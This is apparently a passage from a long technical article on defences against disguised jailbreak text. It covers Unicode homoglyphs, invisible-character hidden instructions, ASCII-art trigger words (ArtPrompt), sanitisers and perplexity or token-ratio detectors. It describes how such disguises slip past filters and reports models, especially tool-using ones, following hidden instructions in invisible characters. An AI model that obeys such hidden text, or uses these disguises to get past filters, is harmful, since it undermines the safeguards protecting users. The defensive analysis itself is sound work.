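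Replacing homoglyphs before normalising can change a word. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, says the confusables table has about 6,565 characters. NFKC and the table disagree on the old long "ſ", for example. NFKC turns it into "s", the letter it represents, while the table maps it to "f", which it resembles. In a quotation from an old book, "ſun" becomes "sun" if normalisation comes first and "fun" if the table is applied first.

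**Undoing substitutions too early.** A rule that changes "3" to "e" misses a full-width "３" until NFKC has made it an ordinary digit.

A simple check is to run the whole procedure twice. If the second run changes anything, the first left something unrestored, and the defense should flag the prompt.

Attacks can get through when the filter and the model receive different texts. Restoring only the model's copy of the prompt lets disguised words past the filter. Restoring only the filter's copy fails when a message is hidden in invisible characters, because restoration removes the message, the filter approves the harmless text that remains, and the model still receives the message in full.

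In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a system has classified it again. For prompts, this means running the filter after the last restoration step, on the exact text the model will receive. The filter and the model may still split that text into tokens differently.

### Hidden instructions and access to tools

Invisible characters can break up a word, but they can also hide a whole message inside an ordinary-looking document. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow such messages. The visible text was one of 30 trivia questions, and the hidden text told the model to reply with a word other than the question's answer. Some messages used zero-width characters, and others used tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic alphabet. Graves counted a model as complying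 only if it gave the hidden word and not the answer to the visible question.

Each model took the test with and without a tool for running Python code. The table shows how often the models complied across 8,308 outputs, including answers to control questions without hidden text.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
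| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool lets a model write a short program that converts the characters into readable letters, so it doesn't have to work out the message from an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Graves found such programs in the compliant responses. A model with tools can also do more damage than a wrong answer would, since it may be able to change files or send messages.

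These averages overstate the risk from an ordinary malicious web page. In three of the four test conditions, the prompt contained hints that hidden text was present, and in two of those it explained the full encoding. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1 per cent without the tool and 0 to 11 per cent with it. With both the tool and hints, compliance reached 98 to 100 per cent in the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who controls only a document normally can't add hints to the developer's instructions, so the high figures mainly measure what the models can decode when told to.

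The defender has to remove the hidden characters before tokenisation. After that, the model may decode the message or copy it into a program, and cleaning up the answer is too late to prevent this. The defender also has to remove hidden characters from each web page or file a tool returns, before the system adds that text to the model's input. If a program the model writes opens the original file, the hidden characters will still be there, so Graves also suggests flagging programs that appear to decode Unicode.

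Removing only one kind of invisible character would leave some models exposed. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the zero-width messages but almost none of the tag-character messages. Under the same conditions, Opus 4 followed all the tag-character messages and 48 to 68 per cent of the zero-width ones.

### A sanitiser fixed in advance and one written to a list

How well restoration works depends on whether its author thought of the right characters. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured this on Laya, an open classifier with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. Unlike a chat model, it writes no text, so it can neither refuse a request nor give a harmful answer.

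An attack on Laya succeeds if it makes the classifier choose wrongly. The results therefore don't measure jailbreaks, and Khan and P make no claim about generative models. The results are more relevant to filters, many of which are also small classifiers.

The study made 81 kinds of edit to 566 synthetic texts. The figures here are for a version of Laya that the team fine-tuned. It chose correctly on 87.1 per cent of the unaltered texts, and success rates count only the texts it got right before they were edited.

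Character changes reduced the model's correct answers more than any inserted sentence did. The model lost 72 per cent of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, 71 per cent when the letters were full-width, and 57 per cent when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced every letter that has one. The more a change increased the number of tokens, the more correct answers the model tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

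Khan and P wrote two sanitisers, programs that clean the text before the classifier receives it. They designed the fixed one using only a limited set of attacks, including zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters, and locked its code before seeing any results on the other attacks. It removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words and deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases.

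They also wrote the informed sanitiser before seeing any results, but with the full list of attacks in mind. It applies NFKC, removes all format and control characters, strips leftover accents from Latin letters, and replaces both Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. It also has broader rules for deleting sentences.

The table shows attack success, which for Unicode tricks is the share of correct answers lost. In the other rows, it is how often the classifier chose the attacker's option.

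| Attack | No sanitiser | Fixed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences used to design the fixed sanitiser | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| New sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Instructions with disguised wording | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |

The fixed sanitiser removed about a third of the damage from the Unicode tricks, and the informed one removed nearly all of it. Both use simple rules and were tested on the same texts and classifier. They differ mainly in which characters their rules cover, which depended on what the team knew when writing the rules.

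Even the fixed sanitiser's improvement probably came from tricks it already covered. Its design set used zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters at a rate of 30 per cent, so other rates of the same tricks presumably belong to the 12 held-out Unicode tests. The study reports three of these: the two heaviest versions, which cost 72 and 57 per cent of correct answers, and a light Cyrillic version, which cost 5.7 per cent. Undoing these three and nothing else would lower the average by

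(72 + 57 + 5.7) / 12 = 11.2 percentage points

This is exactly the drop from 34.9 to 23.7 per cent. On this reading, the fixed sanitiser gave essentially no protection against unfamiliar characters.

The 1.5 per cent therefore measures how well rules can work against tricks their author has listed. Khan and P treat the informed sanitiser's results as an upper bound for rules of this kind. The informed sanitiser may still do somewhat better on new tricks than the fixed sanitiser, because it removes whole categories of characters, including ones nobody had thought to list. The study can't show how much this would help, since the team knew all the tricks in the test.

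The informed sanitiser had no effect on instructions with disguised wording, such as digits in place of letters. Digits are ordinary ASCII, so NFKC does not change them, and the sanitiser's description includes no step for turning them back into letters. A defender who needs that protection has to add a separate step to reverse the substitutions.

Restoration worked much better than training for the characters that restoration covers. Fine-tuning Laya on texts with character noise reduced the success of the Unicode tricks by only 3.7 points, while the informed sanitiser reduced it by 33.4 points.

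An attacker who could try many inserted sentences did far better than these averages suggest. Khan and P let a simulated attacker choose the best of 34 held-out strings for each text. Success against the fixed sanitiser rose from an average of 18.3 per cent to 84.2 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent without a sanitiser. Success against the informed sanitiser reached 54.0 per cent. None of these strings relied on character changes alone, so the result mostly reflects weaknesses in the phrase rules.

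Neither sanitiser measurably lowered accuracy on unaltered text. That is encouraging for classifiers, but only 120 of the 566 texts were multilingual. Superscripts and accents also rarely affect the choice between a few labels, whereas they often matter when a model has to write an answer.

### Damage to legitimate text

The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they can remove distinctions that affect its meaning. The other restoration steps carry similar risks.

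**Other languages.** Some scripts need invisible joiners, which control whether neighbouring letters connect. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), deleting a joiner from a Persian word changes its meaning from "a letter" to "names of". Deleting another spoils the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka". The document's rules allow joiners only where a script needs them. Latin letters don't connect this way, so the rules would remove every joiner from an English sentence but keep the one in the Persian word. The Consortium wrote the rules for names such as web addresses, and they may be too strict for running text.

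Stripping accents is also risky. Yoruba uses them to mark tone, and some of its accented letters have no single-character form, so NFKC leaves the accent as a separate character. A rule that deletes these separate accents would turn "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) into "ọkọ" (husband).

Many emoji are sequences held together by a joiner. The emoji for a woman working in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a laptop. The flag of Scotland uses tag characters, so removing them leaves a plain black flag. Graves recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use, rather than deleting whole categories of characters. This protects emoji and joiners better, but it has the same weakness as Khan and P's fixed sanitiser, which covered only the tricks they had listed.

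NFKC turns "10⁶" into "106" and a recipe's "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups". It also replaces the script letter "ℋ" with an ordinary "H", though a physicist may use the two for different quantities in the same equation.

Most code is plain ASCII, so normalisation doesn't change it, but the later steps can break it. Undoing digit substitutions might rename a variable from "s1ze" to "size", and removing spaces can change what a line of Python does.

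Restoration can also hide the problem a user is asking about, such as the misspelling in "recieve". If a program fails because one variable name contains a Cyrillic "а" and the system silently replaces it with a Latin "a", the model may answer that nothing is wrong.

The system can prevent this by comparing the raw text with the restored text and giving both the filter and the model a short note of any changes, such as "one Cyrillic letter replaced in line 12". For invisible characters, the note should give only their number and type, because decoding a hidden message into the note would deliver its instruction to the model in plain words.

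Silently removing a zero-width space from inside an English word seems reasonable, because the user is unlikely to need it. In mathematics, code and text that mixes scripts, it is safer to apply NFC, which keeps superscripts and script letters, and to flag anything else that looks odd. The model then receives text close to the original, so the filter has to check that text as well as the fully restored version.

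## Why words drawn as letter shapes survive

A letter-shape drawing consists of ordinary characters, so restoration leaves it alone. The other transformations do change it, but most of them leave the word readable. This is "TEA" in # signs and spaces:

```
##### #####  ### 
  #   #     #   #
  #   ####  #####
  #   #     #   #
  #   ##### #   #
```

The drawing has five rows of 17 positions (counting the blank at the end of the first row), with 39 filled and 46 blank. With the four line breaks, that makes 89 characters, and none is a T, an E or an A. A filter that searches for the word finds nothing, because the word exists only in how the characters are arranged. For example, the T has a stem because the third position is filled in every row.

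Such a drawing can absorb damage because it is redundant. Picking one of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings takes about 14 yes-or-no choices, while the drawing uses 85, one for each position.

### What each transformation does to the rows and columns

A model receives the drawing as one long sequence of tokens, not as a grid, so it has to use each mark's place in the sequence to work out which marks are above each other. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) suggest in *ASCIIEval* that tokenisers make this harder by joining neighbouring characters without regard to the columns.

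Suppose a tokeniser uses one token for each run of identical characters. "TEA" drawn as letter shapes then takes 40 tokens, and the T's stem below the bar falls on tokens 9, 18, 25 and 34, at uneven steps of nine, seven and nine. If every character is a separate token, the drawing takes 89 tokens, but each mark in the stem comes exactly 18 tokens after the one above. Changing the token boundaries therefore leaves the shape intact, and splitting the text into single characters might even make the columns easier to follow.

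Inserted spaces do move the columns. Here a defender has written three new splits into the text, one each in the first, third and fifth rows:

```
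## ### #####  ### 
  #   #     #   #
  #   ## ##  #####
  #   #     #   #
  #   #### # #   #
```

Each inserted space pushes the rest of its row one place to the right. The next row starts at the left edge, so the shifts don't accumulate from row to row. A space after every character would distort the drawing even less, since all the columns would spread out evenly.

Random edits add specks. SmoothLLM, which votes over altered copies of a prompt, would swap eight or nine of the 89 characters at a rate of 10 per cent. This copy has nine swaps:

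```
##k## #####7 ### 
v #   #     #   #
  #   ##%#  #####
  #   #  t  #   w
  # 2 #b### # M #
```

Four of the swaps hit # signs, but a "k" or a "%" still marks the position, so the strokes survive. Only a swap to a blank would erase part of a letter. Replacing a line break does more damage because it joins two rows. Nine random swaps hit at least one of the four line breaks in about 35 per cent of copies. The other 65 per cent keep all five rows in place, so intact copies usually form the majority in the vote.

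Unicode normalisation changes nothing here, but some text-cleaning programs also reduce every run of spaces to one. That ruins the drawing:

```
##### ##### ###
# # # #
# #### #####
# # # #
# ##### # #
```

It also ruins Python code and any table that uses spaces for alignment. It wouldn't affect a drawing with visible characters in the background.

Paraphrasing is the hardest to predict, because a drawing contains no sentence to reword. The rewriting model might copy the rows exactly and change only the words around them, or it might drop or garble the rows. The defender does best if the model works out the word and writes "tea", because the filter and the target model then receive ordinary text.

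### The ArtPrompt results

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced ArtPrompt, an attack that replaces a word likely to trigger a refusal with a drawing of its letters. They tested it with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench on five models from 2023, so the results don't describe today's assistants. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated the reply 5 out of 5 for harm, which is stricter than counting every reply without a refusal phrase.

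The table shows attack success in per cent when the attacker could use several styles of drawing.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 32 | 52 | 76 | 20 | 52 |
| Perplexity filter | 78 | 28 | 50 | 76 | 18 | 50 |
| Paraphrasing | 70 | 36 | 8 | 52 | 30 | 39 |
| Retokenisation | 54 | 56 | 30 | 86 | 32 | 52 |

Paraphrasing helped most, though nearly all of the improvement came from Claude and Gemini. Jiang and colleagues think rewording can disrupt the arrangement of the drawing. The perplexity filter stopped almost nothing.

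Retokenisation did not change the average, which stayed at 129 successful attacks in 250 attempts. It prevented 23 on GPT-3.5 and Claude but added 23 on the other three models. The dropout rate was 0.2, whereas Jain and colleagues had found 0.4 best against suffixes. The four commercial models took only text, so the team must have written the new splits as added spaces, which changed the drawing as well as its tokens.

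### How much 50 requests can show

With 50 requests per condition, each request is worth two percentage points, and chance alone can move the results a long way. For success rates p₁ without the defence and p₂ with it, the usual 95 per cent margin for the difference is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50 )

Applying this to retokenisation gives the following changes in percentage points:

| Model | Change | 95% interval |
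|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | −42 to −6 |
| GPT-4 | +24 | +5 to +43 |
| Claude 2 | −22 | −41 to −3 |
| Gemini Pro | +10 | −5 to +25 |
| Llama 2 | +12 | −5 to +29 |

Of the three rises, only the one on GPT-4 is clearly larger than chance would explain. The average change of zero has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Paraphrasing's average reduction of 12 points is better supported, with an interval from about 5 to 20.

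The formula treats the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same requests. Comparing them request by request could narrow the intervals, but this can't be done from the published totals. The strongest possible case on Gemini is that five failed attacks became successes and none went the other way. Five changes in the same direction would still happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

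A second test restricted the attacker to a single style of drawing. Retokenisation lowered the average rate from 36 to 29 per cent. GPT-4's rate rose again, from 16 to 36 per cent, while Gemini's barely changed and Llama 2's fell slightly. Because the two tests shared requests, the second GPT-4 rise is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

### Reading the drawing or guessing the word

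Jiang and colleagues' own recognition test casts doubt on the idea that the attack works because the model reads the drawing, even if safety training misses it. They built one set of 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits in 234 styles, and another of 8,000 strings of two to four characters. The table gives the share that each model identified exactly.

| Model | Single characters | Short strings |
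|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.19% | 3.26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50% | 0.10% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 0.31% |
| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 0.25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.01% | 0.44% |

GPT-4's lower accuracy on strings is roughly what we would expect from its accuracy on single characters. If it read each character correctly a quarter of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 5 per cent of these strings right. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step improved recognition only slightly.

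GPT-3.5 recognised only one drawn string in a thousand, yet 78 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the missing word from the rest of the prompt. In "How long should I steep my [drawing] before adding milk?", a model would still give advice about tea even if it couldn't read the drawing. The attack also used styles that models read relatively well, so the recognition scores understate what the models could read during it. This is a weaker explanation, because it is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

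If the model relies heavily on guessing the drawn word from the rest of the request, destroying the drawing is a weaker defence than it appears, because the model can still guess the word without it. A filter then has to judge the purpose of the whole request with that word missing.

The attack still works better when models can read the letter shapes, but much of its success remains when they read them poorly. When the team switched to styles that models read poorly, average success fell from 52 to 38 per cent. Stacking the letters vertically lowered it to 31 per cent. A cleaner test would replace each drawing with a meaningless block of characters of the same size, so that any remaining success would come from context alone.

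Teaching a model to read the drawings had little effect on its safety. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60 per cent of the single-character drawings, after which it recognised 71.54 per cent of the rest, up from 10.26 per cent. The share of attacks that produced the most harmful answers fell from 72 to 64 per cent. If this test also used 50 requests, as those percentages suggest, that 8-point fall is only four requests, and its margin of error is about 18 points either way.

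The result is weak evidence for their suggestion that such training could reduce the vulnerability, because the fine-tuning taught the model to name characters, not to refuse a request after deciphering it. Better reading could even help an attacker if the model understands the request more clearly but doesn't refuse it.

### Why retokenisation might help the attack

Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the added spaces form a new font, which is even less likely to trigger the model's safety training. The "TEA" drawing shows that added spaces can form a new font in principle, since its letters look different with the spaces but remain legible.

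Another possible explanation is that retokenisation helps the attack by changing the text around the drawing. It splits the whole prompt, including ordinary words, and earlier experiments found that both unusual splits and added spaces can weaken refusals. If this explanation is right, the attack would succeed more often even if the drawing were unchanged.

Llama 2 fits the second explanation better. It recognised only about 1 per cent of single characters, so a new font could hardly make them harder for it to read. But with retokenisation, the share of prompts it answered without a stock refusal phrase rose from 68 to 100 per cent. Paraphrasing, which does not add spaces as retokenisation does, also raised that share to 90 per cent and increased attack success from 20 to 30 per cent.

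However, fewer refusals didn't always mean more harm. In the test with a single style, Llama 2 again went from refusing a third of the prompts to refusing none, but its average harm score rose only from 1.96 to 2.08 on the five-point scale. GPT-3.5 also stopped refusing altogether, yet the attack's success rate against it fell from 72 to 26 per cent. Retokenisation apparently weakened both its refusals and its ability to interpret the request.

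GPT-4's result is harder to explain. With several styles available, it already answered 98 per cent of the prompts without a refusal phrase, so there were few refusals left to remove, yet its average harm score still rose from 3.38 to 4.18. Weaker safety training might produce fuller answers with fewer caveats, but the figures aren't enough to confirm that. GPT-4 was also the best at reading drawings, so the new-font conjecture is more plausible for it than for Llama 2. Another possibility is that the added spaces made the columns easier for GPT-4 to follow.

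Gemini needs no special explanation, because chance could account for its rise.

A later test gives little sign of a general problem. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that retokenisation reduced a similar attack's success on six of seven newer models. Success fell from 61.25 to 42.5 per cent on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 41.25 to 40 per cent on GPT-4o. On the seventh model, Llama 3 8B, it rose from 30 to 31.25 per cent, a difference of two requests out of 160.

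### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The published tests split the drawing and the surrounding words together. An experimenter could split them separately, giving four versions of every prompt. The two explanations then predict different results:

| What gets split | If the new font matters | If refusals weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | baseline | baseline |
| Only the drawing | success rises | no change |
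| Only the words around it | no change | success rises |
| Both | success rises | success rises |

If success rose in both middle rows, that would mean both effects are real. If it rose only in the last row, the effects would depend on each other.

An open model is best for this because the experimenter can change its token boundaries with or without adding spaces. Comparing the two versions would show whether the effect depends on the altered text or only on the tokens. The experimenter should also ask the model to read drawings of harmless words under the same splits. If splitting the drawings raised both recognition and attack success, easier reading would explain the result better than the font hiding the word.

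The study would need more than 50 requests, and about 200 in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise like Llama 2's, from 20 to 32 per cent. Splitting each request at random several times would show how much the results depend on the particular split. Human graders should also check a sample of the replies for actual harm.

This can be tested with harmless requests, which would let anyone publish every prompt and reply. The experimenter could train an open model to refuse questions about tea, then test whether a drawing of the word "TEA" gets past that refusal. A refusal taught this way may be shallower than one learned in real safety training, so the experimenter would need to confirm the result on an ordinary model.

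### When a filter has no context

A chat model can guess a drawn word from the request around it, but a moderation filter that receives only a drawn phrase has no such context. *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) tested this with ToxASCII, a benchmark of 26 toxic phrases, each drawn in 269 styles that people can read easily.

Ten language models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, failed to identify any of the phrases. So did three dedicated moderation tools (OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and the open-source Detoxify). The systems missed content that a filter should catch. This differs from a jailbreak because nobody asked them to do anything harmful.

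It is not so surprising that the models failed every time, because a model that reads a quarter of single characters correctly would read a ten-letter phrase correctly about once in a million attempts. Berezin and colleagues also disguised text with look-alike characters, which got past o1-preview 28 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 41 per cent. They got past three of the other models every time, so against those models the drawings worked no better than this much simpler disguise.

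The models often guessed that a drawing said "hello" or "hello world", which suggests that they recognised it as drawn text but could not read it. In a separate test, GPT-4o detected every drawing in the standard styles, while Mistral Nemo detected only 20 per cent. The team also designed two kinds of drawing to avoid detection, and GPT-4o's rate fell to 16 per cent on one and zero on the other. A filter can therefore flag many drawings without reading them, but an attacker can make drawings that are harder to detect.

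Berezin and colleagues also trained two Llama 3.1 models to read drawn phrases. The share of phrases that got past the model fell from 100 to 35 per cent for the smaller one and to 18 per cent for the larger. But the training used only five phrases, each in many styles, and the models handled new styles much better than new phrases. They may have learned to pick the right phrase from a short list, which wouldn't help a filter that has to read whatever a user draws. Of the drawings designed to avoid notice, 96 per cent still got past the larger model.

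### How well newer models read drawings

The most direct recent test is *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026), which studied whether drawn text could serve as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Chong generated 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, drew them in more than 50 styles, and asked models to transcribe them. When the drawings were supplied as text, no model transcribed a single string exactly. The table shows how similar the models' answers were to the correct strings when the drawings were supplied as text or as pictures.

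| Model | Similarity, text | Similarity, picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5% | 28.2% |

A model can read some characters correctly and still score zero on exact answers. A model with an independent 50% chance of reading each character correctly would get only about one string in 580 completely right, assuming an even mix of lengths. The similarity scores are more informative and suggest that Gemini read a fair number of characters, while several of the others may have done little better than guess.

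Random strings are also harder to read than the words in a jailbreak prompt. If a model reads "T_A" in a question about milk, it can supply the missing letter, but it has no context for completing "7Q_x2". The models ran at their default settings, and most answered the text version in under five seconds, so they probably did little reasoning. In another example, Chong used the highest reasoning settings and gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a simple drawing. Both failed, and Gemini got one character right after more than 145 seconds. Chong had no data on how well people read the same drawings.

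Jia and colleagues tested models on drawings of objects, such as animals and vehicles, which require no spelling. The models chose among four labels for each of 3,526 drawings. People chose correctly 98.33 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was the best model on text, almost 20 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3, the leading open model. Scores dropped quickly below the top few models. After special training, a small Qwen model came fifth with 35.66 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

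The text-only models did best on short drawings, where a few distinctive characters sit next to each other. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models recognise dense local patterns but struggle when a shape spreads over many rows. This fits the tokenisation problem with the T's stem. It also suggests that a compact drawing of a dog may be much easier for a model than a word in large letters, so success with object drawings doesn't show how well models read words.

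Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, ran a similar four-choice test on 5,135 drawings, and the models scored higher. Given the drawings as text, GPT-4o chose correctly 75.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5 mini 61.4 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.8 per cent. The older GPT-4o may have beaten GPT-5 mini partly because the test limited answers to 50 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Scores in Jia and colleagues' test may have been lower because the wrong answers were objects closely related to the right one.

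Models generally did better when they received the drawing as an image. With images, all three models in Luo and colleagues' comparison scored 76 to 77 per cent, and GPT-5 reached 87.81 per cent in the test by Jia and colleagues. Adding the text to the image usually did not help and often made the results worse. Luo and colleagues also rendered drawings in a font whose characters have different widths, which misaligns the columns. GPT-5 still chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time, so image-reading models can also tolerate a good deal of misalignment.

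All of these tests measure how well models read, not how often they refuse. Yang and colleagues' results give some idea of how often somewhat older models refuse. With no added defence, their attack obtained the most harmful kind of answer in 25 per cent of attempts on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 61.25 per cent on DeepSeek-V3. A model that reads drawings better might refuse more often, especially if it writes the word while reasoning, as Qwen 3 4B did with broken words. Or it might guess the word from context and answer without writing it down.

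## Detecting disguised prompts and reading what they say

In the tests by Berezin and colleagues, GPT-4o noticed every drawing in the standard styles but couldn't read the phrases. When no transformation removes the disguise, a defender needs both to notice that a prompt contains disguised text and to work out what the text means. Noticing is much easier, because a program can detect improbable text and broken tokens without understanding the text.

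### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) )

This is the same as multiplying the n probabilities, inverting the product and taking the nth root. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The tea is hot" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 250, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token were a stray bracket with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be 100.

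A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt can miss a short burst of gibberish in a long, ordinary prompt. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and the next 10 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if any stretch has too high a perplexity.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions, with windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so neither filter would stop one of those requests in plain English. The whole-prompt filter missed 1 per cent of the suffix attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter caught every attack.

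They also made the optimiser favour probable text. Nearly all the resulting suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. When the optimiser favoured probable text more strongly, the attack became useless. Suffixes of 10 tokens passed the windowed filter more often than the usual 20-token ones, at 32 per cent. The windowed filter did well for such a simple defence, though this result depends on optimisers being as weak as they were in 2023.

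A later test was much less favourable. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 13 guards, or versions of guards, protecting Llama 3 8B against nine kinds of attack. The whole-prompt perplexity filter let through 62 per cent of suffix attacks and every prompt from the other eight. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 13 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so its threshold was probably very lenient. The team had set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a rule that lets a single oddly worded request raise it for all prompts.

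### False alarms in a million prompts

The filters that Jain and colleagues tested passed an average of 93.71 per cent of ordinary prompts when they checked the whole prompt, and 91.13 per cent when they checked it in windows. Because attacks are rare, most of the prompts that such filters flag may still be ordinary. If a service receives a million prompts and 0.1 per cent of them are hostile, the whole-prompt filter flags 6.29 per cent of the 999,000 ordinary prompts, or about 63,000, and at most 1,000 hostile ones.

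In general, if a share b of prompts is hostile, and the filter flags a share r of hostile prompts and f of ordinary ones, the share of alarms that are real is

b × r / ( b × r + (1 − b) × f )

Even with r = 1, only 1.6 per cent of the whole-prompt filter's alarms would be real. For the windowed filter, the share would be 1.1 per cent, with about 89,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent. The true r is well below 1, because many hostile prompts use ordinary language.

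A flag from such a filter is very weak evidence against a user, but it can still help in choosing which prompts to paraphrase, as Jain and colleagues recommend. If only the flagged 6.3 per cent of prompts are paraphrased, and paraphrasing lowers answer quality by about 10 per cent, as it did for Vicuna, the average loss over all prompts is about 0.6 per cent.

### Characters per token

A tokeniser has to build unfamiliar strings from small pieces, so disguised text tends to have fewer characters per token than ordinary English. "tiktoken is great!", whose first word is invented, has 3.0. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives a longer example, a 613-character English passage that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters each. After a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or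 2.1 characters each.

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each one in five ways:

- binary code
- Base64, a standard way to write any data in 64 plain characters
- a Caesar cipher with a shift of three
- reversed text
- digits in place of letters

They then looked for the threshold that best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones with each of four tokenisers.

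| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The study reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, but no separate false-alarm rate, which has to be estimated from the table. With each tokeniser, accuracy is the same for four very different encodings. This suggests that the filter missed almost none of the encoded prompts and that nearly all the errors were false alarms on the ordinary prompts, which the four tests share. If so, an overall error rate of 0.4 per cent means that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8 per cent of the ordinary prompts, because each test has equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts. The estimated false-alarm rate is about 0.4 per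 cent for Llama 3.2, 0.8 per cent for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and 1.2 per cent for Gemma 3.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, the service with a million prompts would get about 8,000 false alarms. That is far fewer than 63,000, but still eight for every true alarm it could get. Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the test. Their datasets cover subjects such as a video game, science and ethical decisions, so they may contain less code and fewer web addresses and serial numbers than real chats do.

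The measure adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise every prompt anyway. Calculating perplexity requires a language model, and in the same study perplexity alone did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the ordinary ones.

**One disguised word.** The study encoded whole prompts, but an attacker may disguise a single word, which hardly changes the prompt's average number of characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking the average in a sliding window and show an example with five tokens, but they don't report how often this raises false alarms. For example, at GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, "tiktoken is great!" just passes as a whole, but a three-token window would flag the harmless name "tiktoken", which has eight characters in three tokens, or about 2.7 per token.

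**Other languages.** Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits one character in these scripts into several tokens. For example, it uses six tokens for the three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?"). When these tokens are decoded one at a time, they produce more characters than the original text has, which marks the text as a script GPT-2 handles poorly rather than an English prompt in code. This reduces false alarms for speakers of those languages, but the study doesn't test whether the method detects disguised Chinese or Arabic.

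### Long runs of one symbol

Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test letter-shape drawings. The measure may fail on some of them because tokenisers often have single tokens for long runs of spaces or # signs, which raises the number of characters per token. The small "TEA" drawing would still be flagged, since it has only 2.2 characters per token even with one token for each run.

Drawing the same letters twice as wide doubles the length of every run of repeated characters without adding more runs. The drawing then has 174 characters in 40 tokens, or about 4.4 characters per token, which is similar to normal English. Blank margins would raise the ratio further. Long runs probably also lower perplexity, since another # is easy to predict after several in a row. This is consistent with the perplexity filter's near-total failure against drawn words in the ArtPrompt tests.

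A defender can correct for this by shortening each run of a repeated character to one character in a copy used only for the measurement. "TEA" then has one character per token at any width. The same correction would also flag tables, dividing lines and indented code, so the defender needs a separate check for drawings, perhaps one that looks for several rows of similar length made from only two or three symbols.

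### An odd prompt may be honest

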